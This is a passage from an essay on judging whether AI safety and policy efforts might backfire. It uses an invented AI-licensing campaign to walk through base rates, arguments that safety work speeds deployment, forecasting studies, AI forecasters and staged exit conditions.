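Even a well-supported estimate of harm may not stop a harmful programme. The prison visits continued despite the evidence against them. In 2003, a year after the first version of the review, Illinois enacted a law requiring Chicago's schools to identify students at risk of crime and take them on tours of state prisons. The television series *Beyond Scared Straight* later became the most popular in its channel's history.

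### From a base rate to an estimate

Based on the crime figures, the coalition can start with an estimate of about 10 percent for the chance that its licensing campaign does harm. It then has to adjust that estimate for the ways its plan differs from a crime prevention programme. One important difference is that AI developers will try to rewrite the licensing rule, which teenagers on a prison visit cannot do with their programme.

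The coalition could list the main routes to harm and estimate the chance that each would be enough to make the campaign harmful overall. The figures in this table are invented.

| Route to harm | Chance |
|---|---|
| Legislators weaken the rule and use it to override stricter state laws | 10 percent |
| Licences keep out competitors and leave a few companies with too much power | 8 percent |
| Officials assume that a licensed model is safe and drop other precautions | 7 percent |
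| The campaign turns one political party against AI safety | 5 percent |
| Something the coalition has not thought of | 4 percent |

If the routes are independent, the chance that the campaign avoids all of them is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 70 percent. That leaves a 30 percent chance of harm, the figure in the first calculation. That chance is lower if the routes tend to occur together, and higher if several harms that are tolerable individually could together outweigh the benefit.

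This total is three times the starting estimate, and the coalition should be able to explain why its campaign is that much riskier than a typical crime programme. Fear of the developers' lobbyists might justify the difference, but finding every story in the table easy to imagine after a lively pre-mortem would not.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Some arguments imply that a whole category of safety work tends to backfire. Planners can include such an argument in their estimate by splitting it into steps and judging how likely each step is to be true.

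In November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, made such an argument in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A safety problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to grasp or in a common blind spot. Dai's examples in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* include people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger of relying on AI systems for safety research when they are bad at philosophy.

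Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see that it has unsolved problems. Solving a problem that is legible to them therefore brings deployment forward, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. If so, work on highly legible problems does little good and may do harm. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

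Suppose a team wants to stop users from tricking chatbots into giving dangerous instructions, which is a very legible problem. The team might estimate:

- a 30 percent chance that leaders would otherwise delay a powerful system because of this problem
- a 50 percent chance that, if so, the team's work would bring the release forward
- a 60 percent chance that, if it did, the lost time would do more harm than the solution did good

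Multiplied together, these give a 9 percent chance that the project backfires in this way.

Most critics who replied to the post doubted the first step. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders deploy flawed systems anyway, this route to harm disappears, and solving legible problems does more good because the public would otherwise be exposed to them. The same belief about leaders affects both p and G, so the team should revise them together.

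Another objection, which Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that people may have to solve legible problems first. Training today's models to behave well could teach researchers what they need to know to align much more capable ones. Dai would ask in return whether some even less legible problems would be safer to work on. A different critic thought Dai had missed a more direct danger, that the usual solutions to legible problems make the illegible ones worse, which could happen even if leaders never delay anything.

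The licensing rule would make Dai's first step more likely to hold, because developers would have to wait for a licence. But a developer that solved every problem in the licence test could go ahead even if the test had missed other problems. The coalition could reduce this risk by letting the regulator add tests as researchers discover new problems.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures in general may be dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, the climber asks for chalk, which would help the climber get higher but would not prevent the fall. A fall without the chalk would break a few bones, but a fall from the greater height the chalk makes possible may be fatal, so it would be wrong to give the climber the chalk.

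The argument about AI has three main premises:

1. A serious AI failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.

If all three are true, safety measures make the expected result worse. Cappelen and colleagues say the argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a front door, since neither makes the next accident or burglary more dangerous. They present it as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible, and consider three kinds of reply.

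Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve fast enough to prevent a serious failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment. They also argue that near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve, just as the centre of a bullseye is much harder to hit than the rest of it, while doing damage requires no aim. AI could help with safety too, but if its power to protect and its power to harm stay closely matched, its power to harm will sometimes be greater, and one such moment could be enough for a serious failure.

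A second group wants to limit the damage when AI fails, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles and may also make the timing of failure less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows at an increasing rate. For example, if the damage equals the square of the year in which AI fails, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 1 or year 9, the average date is still year 5, but the average damage is 41 units. They concede that some measures could be worthwhile even though they help the climber go higher, such as handles on the cliff that the climber can also grab during a fall.

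The third group objects to judging a measure by the first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist is going to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first attack worse, because it now falls on the town, but clearly saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone can be so sure that an AI catastrophe is coming whatever people do. People could also learn from the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the case against chalk applies again to each later climb, but this assumes that the climber has learned nothing that would prevent the next fall.

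The argument depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that, without a safety measure, AI is certain to fail and do 10 units of damage. With the measure, AI might never fail, but if it does, it will be more powerful and do 40 units. The measure does harm only if it leaves the chance of failure above 25 percent. For any measure, then, planners can estimate how much it reduces the chance that AI ever fails seriously and how much more powerful it allows AI to become before it fails.

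For the licensing campaign, the answer depends on what the licences do. If they mainly reassure investors, who then pay for more powerful models, they are like chalk. If the regulator refuses to license models above a certain level of power, that is like keeping the climber near the ground, and the third premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues mention restrictions on research and hardware as policies that might follow from their argument.

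The coalition should avoid counting the same danger twice. In both Dai's argument and the climbing argument, solving safety problems lets developers go ahead with more powerful systems. If the coalition added each as an independent route, its estimate of p would be too high.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

The coalition assigned a 4 percent chance to the last row of its table, which covers routes to harm it has not thought of. If it changes that figure to 25 percent and keeps the other rows the same, p rises from 30 to 45 percent, and the campaign goes from worthwhile to harmful on average. No evidence in the table supports one figure over the other.

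Anthony DiGiovanni, the researcher who compiled *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can call work on AI risk good or bad on balance "without making an arbitrary call", partly because some of its effects are undiscovered. A longer list of risks does not solve this problem, because it still leaves out the effects that nobody has discovered.

The coalition's table leaves out unexpected benefits, such as a licensing office that happens to detect a cyberattack, so its total may be too high. But there is no particular reason to think that unknown benefits and unknown harms roughly cancel. Past efforts to spread knowledge and cooperation may have done good because they took place in fairly ordinary societies, and a world with extremely capable AI might not be one. Technological progress has also already done some harm, by making factory farming worse for animals.

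Another reply is that deliberate planning should still do better than none. Suppose two equally skilled teams are about to play an unfamiliar board game. One spends an hour studying the rules and discussing strategy, and the other does neither. The first team has had no feedback, and some of its ideas may be counterproductive, but most people would bet on it to win. By the same reasoning, researchers who think in advance about how an AI system could fail should do better, on average, than researchers who do not.

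This is a good argument for thinking before acting, but a weaker one for any particular action, because a board game has known rules and an agreed way to win, and AI policy has neither. People with different values may use published research in ways its authors would regret. Both teams also have to play the game, whereas a coalition that studies its campaign carefully may conclude that it should not go ahead.

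Some defenders of safety research reply more narrowly that certain projects, such as working out what would happen if a programming error reversed an AI system's goal, help on some plausible views and do no harm on any. Researchers can carry out such projects without settling every disagreement about values. If a project has a clear and specific benefit, only a comparably clear and specific danger should stop it. A firefighter does not refuse to spray a burning wall because wetting it might have some unknown effect. Sceptics accept that such projects may exist but think they are rare, because most work on AI could reduce one danger while increasing another. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many such projects there are. The licensing campaign is not one of them, because it could do harm in several specific ways.

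DiGiovanni's objection does not support inaction either, because if nobody can say whether the campaign would make the world safer, it is equally unclear whether cancelling it would.

### Deciding with a range

A coalition that accepts part of the objection could give a range for p instead of a single figure. Suppose it thinks the chance of harm is between 20 and 50 percent but has no good reason to choose a number within that range. With the original gain of 10 and loss of 15, the campaign's expected value could be from +5 to −2.5.

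| Chance of harm | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 5 |
| 30 percent | 2.5 |
| 40 percent | 0 |
| 50 percent | −2.5 |

The calculation no longer gives an answer, because the break-even probability of 40 percent lies inside the range. A coalition that used the midpoint of 35 percent would go ahead, with an expected value of 1.25, while one that wanted to avoid the worst case would cancel the campaign. Small improvements do not settle the matter. Raising the gain from 10 to 10.5, for example, shifts the range of expected values only slightly, to between −2.25 and 5.4.

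The coalition could try to narrow the range, for instance by running a pilot campaign in one state, although people's record at forecasting the direction of an effect limits how narrow a range it can justify. It could also change the plan so that the decision is the same wherever p lies in the range. Suppose the rule would expire after five years unless legislators renewed it. A good rule might lapse, so the coalition lowers the gain from 10 to 9. A bad rule would do less lasting damage, so it lowers the loss from 15 to 8. The break-even probability is now about 53 percent, and the expected value is positive across the whole range, from 0.5 to 5.6. This works only if a bad rule would actually expire, and the companies that profited from it would lobby to keep it.

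## How well people forecast the direction of an effect

A coalition that puts the chance of harm at 20 to 50 percent could try to narrow the range by asking well-informed people what they expect its campaign to do. Most research on forecasting is only indirectly relevant, because it concerns events. In a funding request on Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, the economist David Bernard distinguished "state" forecasts, which predict what the world will be like, from "impact" forecasts, which predict the difference an action makes. Whether Congress will pass an AI licensing law by 2028 is a state forecast, and whether the law would make a serious accident less likely is an impact forecast. Nobody can observe that difference directly, because we see only what happens with the law or what happens without it.

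Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning a treatment at random and comparing the people who receive it with those who don't. If researchers collect predictions before a trial's results come out, they can measure how well people forecast effects.

### Right direction, wrong size

The Social Science Prediction Platform is a website where researchers ask people to predict the results of studies. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the site, which drew 53,298 forecasts between 2020 and 2024. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

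*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) indicates how large the overestimates can be. Three of the datasets concern "nudges", small changes such as reminders meant to influence behaviour.

| What the nudges were meant to increase | Who made the predictions | Average increase predicted | Average increase found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly visits to a gym | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
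| Flu vaccinations per 100 people | 24 academics | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Percentage of people who did what an agency wanted | 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 | 1.6 |

In all three cases, a prediction that every nudge would have no effect would have been more accurate than the behavioural scientists' predictions. But a prediction of zero does not help a planner who is worried about backfire, because it has no direction. The scientists' average predictions did have the right sign.

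Overestimating a benefit can still lead planners to get the sign of a plan's overall effect wrong, because plans also have side effects. Suppose a campaign's side effects do 2 points of harm. Planners who expect a benefit of 5 points, as the scientists did in the last row, will expect a net gain of 3 points. If the true benefit is 1.6 points, the campaign will instead produce a net loss of 0.4 points.

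### Choosing the better of two policies

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis tested whether academics could predict which of two policies would work better. The study used 9,295 forecasts that 863 academics, mostly economists, had made about seven large experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States. One of the 161 comparisons was between paying Swedes about $24 to get a COVID-19 vaccination and giving them information about the vaccine. The payment raised the vaccination rate by just over 4 percentage points. The information raised it by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance.

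Individual experts picked the payment only 55 percent of the time. Otis drew random groups from the 52 experts who made forecasts for that study and averaged each group's predictions. Groups of ten picked the payment 95 percent of the time. Across all seven experiments, individuals picked the better policy 65 percent of the time and groups of 30 picked it 86 percent of the time.

Averaging works because individual errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error that most people share. If 31 people each had an independent 65 percent chance of being right, a majority of them would be right about 96 percent of the time. Otis's groups did less well, partly because trial results are uncertain, but probably also because most of the experts sometimes made the same mistake. A larger group's average is closer to what experts as a whole believe, so when that belief is wrong, adding people makes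 the group more likely to be wrong.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, and here also it was more accurate than most individual forecasts, beating 96 percent of the forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of just five experts was much more accurate than relying on one.

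In a broader review, *Predicting Social Science Results*, Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025) collected 104 papers that included forecasts of research results. They tried six ways of combining forecasts to choose between two policies and reported that some beat random guessing. These results are less encouraging than those from Otis's seven experiments, which may therefore have been easier to predict than most.

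Deciding whether an action does harm is also a choice between two policies, one of which is to do nothing. But here a forecaster can score well without any skill. About 9 percent of the clear effects in the crime prevention research were harmful, so someone who always predicted a benefit would have been right about 91 percent of the time and missed every harmful result. To find out whether forecasters can detect backfire, researchers would need to count how many harmful programmes the forecasters identify and how many good ones they wrongly reject.

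### The lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which most forecasters got the direction of the effect wrong. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, police stations and similar places in 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. Each wallet was a transparent card case that showed the owner's email address. On average, employees contacted the owner about 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with $13.45.

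In three countries, the researchers also tried a larger sum. They then asked 279 academic economists and 299 other people to predict the US results. The table compares the average predictions with the actual results, which Evans and colleagues also use as an example.

| Money in the wallet | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction | Wallets reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 percent | 69 percent | 39 percent |
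| $13.45 | 65 percent | 69 percent | 57 percent |
| $94.15 | 55 percent | 66 percent | 66 percent |

As a group, the economists expected money in a lost wallet to make almost no difference to the return rate, but it raised the rate by 27 percentage points. Among the economists, 49 percent predicted that the rate would fall as the amount rose, and only 29 percent predicted that it would rise. The public did worse, with 64 percent predicting a fall and 18 percent a rise. Someone who relied on either group's forecasts to get more wallets returned would have taken the money out, which would have backfired by lowering the return rate.

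Cohn and colleagues think forecasters exaggerated the role of self-interest and gave too little weight to the discomfort of feeling like a thief. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained more money. Asking more forecasters would not have helped unless someone had pointed out this discomfort. Planners can underrate a route to harm in the same way, which is a reason to hold a pre-mortem or consult opponents before collecting forecasts.

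The economists predicted the rate for the wallets with the most money exactly, but they got the effect wrong because they overestimated the rate for wallets without money by 30 percentage points. A person can therefore accurately predict what will happen after an action and still be wrong about whether the action helped.

### Collecting and combining forecasts

Planners should average several independent forecasts and then shrink the result toward zero. Averaging reduces the noise in individual forecasts, and shrinking corrects for the optimism that forecasters share. If B is the shared error and V is the variance of the individual errors, the expected squared error of an average of n independent forecasts is roughly

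B² + V/n

In the flu study, B was 2.4 vaccinations per 100 people, and a single expert's expected squared error was 64, so V was about 58. The table shows the formula's results for that study, assuming that the experts made independent errors and were equally optimistic about every text message.

| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One expert | 64.2 |
| Average of 5 experts | 17.5 |
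| Average of 30 experts | 7.8 |
| "No effect" | 4.8 |
| Average of 5 experts, divided by 2 | 3.3 |

Without shrinkage, the average of any number of experts would have done no better than a prediction of zero, because 2.4² is already 5.8. Half the average of five experts would have done better. But nobody knew beforehand that 2 was the right number to divide by, and the right number would have been about 3 for the last row of the nudge table and 15 for the gym visits. The best guide to choosing it is how far similar past forecasts have overshot.

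Shrinking an estimate raises the estimated chance of harm, though it never changes the estimate's sign. If the coalition divided the mean of its bell curve by 3, the estimated chance of harm would rise from 34 to about 45 percent.

Forecasts are less independent when people use the same information. In *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, Atwell and Twyman (2023) warn that good information can improve each person's judgment without improving the group's if everyone relies on it in the same way. The coalition could ask a pollster, an engineer and a former legislative aide to each work from their own sources, and could collect their answers before they talk to one another.

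The coalition should also give more weight to people with a good record of forecasting effects, and should not rely on reputation instead. In the typing experiment, academics with more citations were, if anything, less accurate, though their colleagues had expected the opposite. But accuracy on one treatment predicted accuracy on the others, especially among non-academics. The coalition could therefore test its forecasters first, for example by asking them to predict the results of advert experiments that another group has finished but not published.

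Confidence is also an unreliable substitute for a track record. The Social Science Prediction Platform calls high confidence a warning sign, based on its first 100 projects. But in the typing experiment, confident doctoral students, business students and online workers predicted the size of the results more accurately than their less confident peers, though they were no better at predicting which incentives would work best.

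Whether the coalition needs experts may depend on its question. Online workers ranked the typing incentives as accurately as academics did, although they were much worse at predicting the actual scores. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 127 economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an experiment about education policy. The economists were far more accurate about both average outcomes and effects. Members of the public did better if they reasoned in a structured way, or if the researchers gave them realistic reference figures or paid them for accuracy, but none of this made them as accurate as the economists.

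Finally, planners should ask each forecaster for the probability of harm, as well as for the expected effect. An average can hide disagreement about direction, as it did with the wallets, where nearly a third of the economists expected the opposite of what about half expected. Suppose five people forecast how much the coalition's adverts will change public support for licensing:

| Forecaster | Expected change in support | Chance that support falls |
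|---|---|---|
| A | +8 points | 5 percent |
| B | +6 points | 10 percent |
| C | +5 points | 10 percent |
| D | +2 points | 30 percent |
| E | −1 point | 70 percent |

The average chance that support falls is 25 percent, mostly because of E's estimate. The average expected change is 4 points, or 1.3 after dividing by 3, which makes the gain look small but safe. The coalition should find out what E knows before using either figure.

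### Why a conditional forecast is not a forecast of an effect

The coalition might instead ask how likely a serious AI accident is if Congress passes the licensing law, and how likely one is if it does not. The difference between the answers would reflect both the law's effect and what people would learn about the world from its passing.

Suppose AI is either already dangerous or fairly safe, and Congress is much more likely to act if it is dangerous.

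| | Dangerous world | Safer world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the real world | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Chance that the law passes | 80 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance of an accident without the law | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 40 percent | 8 percent |

The law cuts the risk of an accident by a fifth in both the dangerous world and the safer one. But if it passes, there is an 84 percent chance that the world is the dangerous one, so the chance of an accident is 35 percent. If it does not pass, the world is probably the safer one, and the chance of an accident is 15 percent. Both forecasts are correct, yet a coalition that compared them would wrongly conclude that its law more than doubles the risk.

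Statisticians write the misleading comparison as P(accident | law) − P(accident | no law). The effect of the law is

P(accident | do(law)) − P(accident | do(no law))

where "do" means that someone imposes the choice regardless of which world it is. With the law in force in both worlds, the chance of an accident is 20.8 percent. Without it, the chance is 26 percent. The law therefore lowers the risk by 5.2 percentage points.

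The coalition could estimate the effect more accurately by asking for separate forecasts for each kind of world. It could also ask forecasters to imagine that something unrelated to the danger decides the vote, such as a cancelled flight that makes a senator miss a tied vote. This removes the misleading clue, but the forecasters will still never find out what would have happened if the vote had gone the other way.

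Many conditional forecasts about AI depend on how the technology develops, which a campaigner cannot choose. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), for example, reports what economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public expect to happen to the American economy. Some of the forecasts apply only if progress is "rapid", with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks. These forecasts could help the coalition decide what to prepare for, but they do not show what licensing would change.

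### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can forecast the impact of many versions of a plan for little money. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, imitate the answers of a representative sample of Americans in 70 survey experiments. They predicted the effects in each experiment by comparing the imitated answers across its groups. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters. A later version of the research found that the predictions exaggerated the size of the effects, as human forecasters usually do.

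Simulated answers can look convincing and still predict the wrong effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that models that reproduced individual answers about equally well could differ greatly in how accurately they predicted effects. Choosing instructions that made the answers more realistic sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. A coalition that tested its adverts on simulated voters could not treat lifelike answers as evidence that the predicted effects were right.

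Another approach is to ask a model for the result directly. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system on 276 field experiments, using a mix of true and false conclusions. The system's predictions were right 78 percent of the time. But the experiments were published in journals between 2000 and 2024, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

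*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reduced that risk by using only results that came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. The models read the researchers' plans for 36 studies, nearly all of them randomised, and answered 1,459 questions without internet access. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much the outcome normally varies between people.

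Astra also beat the prediction of zero, which had outperformed the behavioural scientists. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its predictions were only slightly too optimistic. Where it predicted an effect that was 1 point larger, the actual effect was about 0.86 points larger. The human forecasters predicted different experiments, so their results are not directly comparable with Astra's. But Vivalt also cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, on a benchmark of future events.

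The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Each gave ranges that were supposed to contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 percent of the time, and results were harder to predict when the range was wider. This helps in anticipating backfire, because planners can see that the direction of an effect is in doubt when the range is wide and includes zero.

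But the study gives little evidence that AI models can spot a harmful action. Few of the interventions had negative effects, so a model could have done well by predicting that nearly all of them would help a little. The accuracy figures measure the size of errors, not how many of the harmful effects the models predicted.

A coalition also cannot replace a crowd of forecasters by asking one model the same question many times. Astra's answers to repeated requests had a correlation of 0.99, so thirty of them give little more information than one. Changing the instructions, such as by prompting the model to consider similar past studies, did not consistently help either. Models were generally more accurate when the researchers had written a longer description of the study, although those studies may have been easier to predict for other reasons. The coalition should at least write down who will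 see its adverts, what the adverts will say and how it will measure support.

### From trials to AI safety strategy

The forecasting studies are most relevant when the coalition's decision resembles a trial. For example, the coalition could reasonably ask ten people and an AI model which of two adverts will gain more support. A forecast of whether the licensing campaign will make the world safer is much less reliable.

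Trials measure average effects on many people, whereas Congress will pass the licensing law at most once. A forecaster who is right about most trials may still be wrong about that law, and there will be no later attempts to average out the error. Social scientists also have a poor record of predicting changes in society as a whole. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, academics in two tournaments that lasted a year did no better than the public or simple statistical methods. They were predicting future conditions rather than the effects of an intervention, so the results are weaker evidence about forecasting effects, but they suggest that understanding how people behave in experiments may not help experts predict national politics.

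Participants in a trial rarely try to defeat the treatment, but AI developers will fight a licensing campaign and may change their tactics if they learn what the coalition expects. Evans and colleagues included only studies in which collecting forecasts could not affect the outcome, but a forecast for the coalition, like the record of a pre-mortem, could affect it if leaked. Forecasters may also have a stake in the decision and skew their answers to influence it.

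Long delays seem to hinder forecasting less than one might expect, at least in trials. Bernard collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials that had measured effects for at least five years. In a later update on Manifund, Bernard reported that experienced forecasters predicted both short-run and long-run effects better than academics did, and that both groups did better than the public. But these trials tested fixed programmes, whereas the licensing law would have to deal with AI systems that do not exist yet.

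The hardest problem is the lack of a control group. If the law passes and no serious accident follows, nobody will know whether the law prevented one. The coalition then cannot tell which forecasters were right, so it cannot build the track records it needs to weight their next forecasts.

A partial solution is to ask forecasters about steps the coalition can test. It could randomly choose which towns see its adverts and compare forecasts of support with the results. It could do the same with briefings for legislators' staff, and ask which restrictions the staff would trade away to get a bill passed. Each test would give forecasters a score and might correct a mistaken belief early. However, someone good at predicting how voters react to an advert may be no better than anyone else at predicting how developers will respond to a licence.

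Even accurate forecasts help only if the coalition acts on them. Evans and colleagues found limited evidence on whether collecting forecasts changes anything, and a changed plan is only rung 3 of the evidence ladder. The coalition could make a change more likely by deciding how it will respond to the forecasts before it sees them. For example, it could commit to redesigning the campaign if the average forecast puts the chance of harm above 40 percent.

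## Staged commitments and exit conditions

The coalition could set a simple exit condition by promising in advance to redesign its campaign if forecasters put the chance of harm above 40 percent, but it would still be acting on a prediction. A staged commitment would let it act on results instead. For example, it could start with six months of adverts and lobbying in one state. This offers no protection if the coalition continues regardless of the results, and people are often reluctant to stop.

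### The parts of an exit condition

A usable exit condition has five parts: something to observe, a threshold, a date, a person who decides, and a prepared way out. The table gives an invented example for one of the coalition's worries, that its campaign will turn one political party against AI safety.

| Part | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Licensing becomes divisive | The gap between the two parties' voters in support for licensing, according to the same pollster before and after |
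| Threshold | The gap grows a lot | The gap grows by 8 points more than in a similar state without the campaign |
| Date | We will keep an eye on it | 1 June 2027, two months before the national launch |
| Person who decides | The coalition | A retired legislator with no role in the campaign, who has to sign before the coalition can spend the money for the next stage |
| Way out | We will rethink | Advertising contracts that the coalition can cancel within a week, three months' pay for staff, and a finished plan for quieter work |

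The observable should be one that supporters and critics of the campaign would interpret the same way. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people decide several times how much to spend on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and later everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending.

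A deadline keeps the coalition from repeatedly waiting for one more poll. A plan for exiting matters because a group that would have to lay off its staff as soon as it stopped has a strong motive to dispute the poll.

Some advice on exit conditions focuses on money. ESCP, a business school, recommends stating a maximum acceptable loss before a project begins, citing the film *Cleopatra*, which cost 22 times its original budget of $2 million. A spending limit is easy to check, but it cannot detect backfire, since a campaign can do great harm while staying within budget.

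Each exit condition also covers only one route to harm. The coalition would need another in case legislators weaken the licensing rule. For example, it could commit to withdrawing its support if a committee adds a clause that overrides stricter laws.

### What a pilot is worth

In the earlier estimate, the campaign had a 70 percent chance of doing good, for a gain of 10 points, and a 30 percent chance of doing harm, for a loss of 15, so launching it at once had an expected value of 2.5 points. Suppose running a pilot first reduces that value by 1 point through expense and delay. The pilot flags 70 percent of campaigns that would do harm, but also 20 percent of those that would do good. The coalition stops if the pilot raises a flag, and stopping prevents all the harm.

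| Type of campaign | Pilot result | Chance | Outcome | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No flag | 56 percent | +10 | +5.6 |
| Good | Flag | 14 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Flag | 21 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | No flag | 9 percent | −15 | −1.35 |

The contributions add up to 4.25, and subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves 3.25. The pilot is therefore better than launching at once.

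If p is the chance of harm, the pilot has an expected value of 7 − 12.5p and launching at once has an expected value of 10 − 25p. The pilot is better than launching at once if p is above 24 percent, and better than doing nothing if p is below 56 percent. If the coalition can only say that p is between 20 and 50 percent, the pilot still has a positive expected value across that whole range.

| Chance of harm | Launch at once | Pilot first |
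|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 5 | 4.5 |
| 30 percent | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 40 percent | 0 | 2 |
| 50 percent | −2.5 | 0.75 |

This assumes that the coalition obeys its own rule. When p is 30 percent, the pilot is worth 3.25 points if the coalition obeys every flag, but only 1.5 if it ignores them all and launches anyway. If it obeys half the time, the pilot is worth 2.375, which is worse than launching without one. If q is the share of flags the coalition obeys, the pilot is worth 1.5 + 1.75q, which beats launching at once only if q is above about 57 percent.

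Stopping after a flag may be hard because many flags are mistaken. The pilot flags 35 campaigns in 100, and 14 of those 35 would have done good, so anyone who calls a flag a false alarm has a 40 percent chance of being right. Going ahead after a flag would still lose 5 points on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 15).

To justify overriding a flag, the coalition would need new evidence that lowered the chance of harm from 60 percent to below the break-even point of 40 percent. Such evidence would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely to appear if the campaign is good as if it is harmful. A second poll by a different company might qualify, but continued staff enthusiasm would not, because staff would probably be enthusiastic either way.

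The coalition may also stop too late. If a harmful campaign has already done a quarter of its damage by the time the pilot reveals it, the coalition loses 3.75 points in 21 percent of cases. That reduces the value of the pilot to 2.46, slightly less than the value of launching at once, even if the coalition always stops when the pilot shows harm. For instance, people could share the coalition's adverts nationally within days and link licensing to one party long before the June poll. The coalition could guard against this by first showing the adverts to a few hundred people in private.

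Other harms develop too slowly for a pilot to detect. A licensing law might take five years to concentrate power in a few companies, and a six-month pilot campaign would not reveal this. The coalition therefore has to defend its assumed 70 percent detection rate separately for each way harm could occur.

### Two experiments on setting limits in advance

The pilot is worth running only if the coalition obeys at least 57 percent of the flags, so its value depends on how often people obey their own rules. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on escalation of commitment, in which people receive bad news about an investment and decide whether to continue it.

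Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways of reducing escalation in 1992. Pala, Vriens and Vennix report in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* that three of the six led people to put less money into the failing option: setting minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed, making failure less threatening, and telling people that others would judge how they made the decision. Listing each option's advantages and disadvantages in detail did not help. Telling people that others would judge them on the outcome made them more committed.

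Five years later, an experiment with senior executives had less encouraging results. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested five aids for deciding whether to stop a failing product launch. Better information helped little, as did having executives write their own stopping rule at the time of the launch. The most effective aid was having a new person decide whether to stop, followed closely by a stopping rule set for the executives in advance. No aid completely removed the bias toward continuing.

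*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45 and 100 percent of the executives in the 1997 experiment kept the failing product, depending on the condition. (That range seems to leave out a control group, in which 14 of 41 did so.) But when the researchers showed the same financial information to 20 academic experts, all of them chose to drop the product.

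The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether people benefit from setting their own limits, probably in part because the researchers measured different outcomes. Simonson and Staw measured how much money people invested, while the executives in the other experiment chose whether to stop or continue. Someone who misses a target and then spends less without stopping would count as a success in the first experiment and a failure in the second.

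The disagreement is also smaller than it looks. Biyalogorsky and colleagues, two of whom had run the 1997 experiment, later wrote that stopping rules weakened escalation, but that some executives ignored the rules they had written.

Spending less may not be enough for the coalition. A campaign with half the budget could still persuade legislators to pass a bad law, which would do just as much damage. The coalition therefore needs a rule that makes it stop campaigning, and the executives' results suggest that somebody else should write that rule.

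A more recent finding also supports using outside rules. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, by Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, summarises two experiments from 2024 with 208 participants. People escalated most when pursuing a goal they had set themselves, less when someone had assigned it to them, and least when they had inherited it.

### Why people misread bad news

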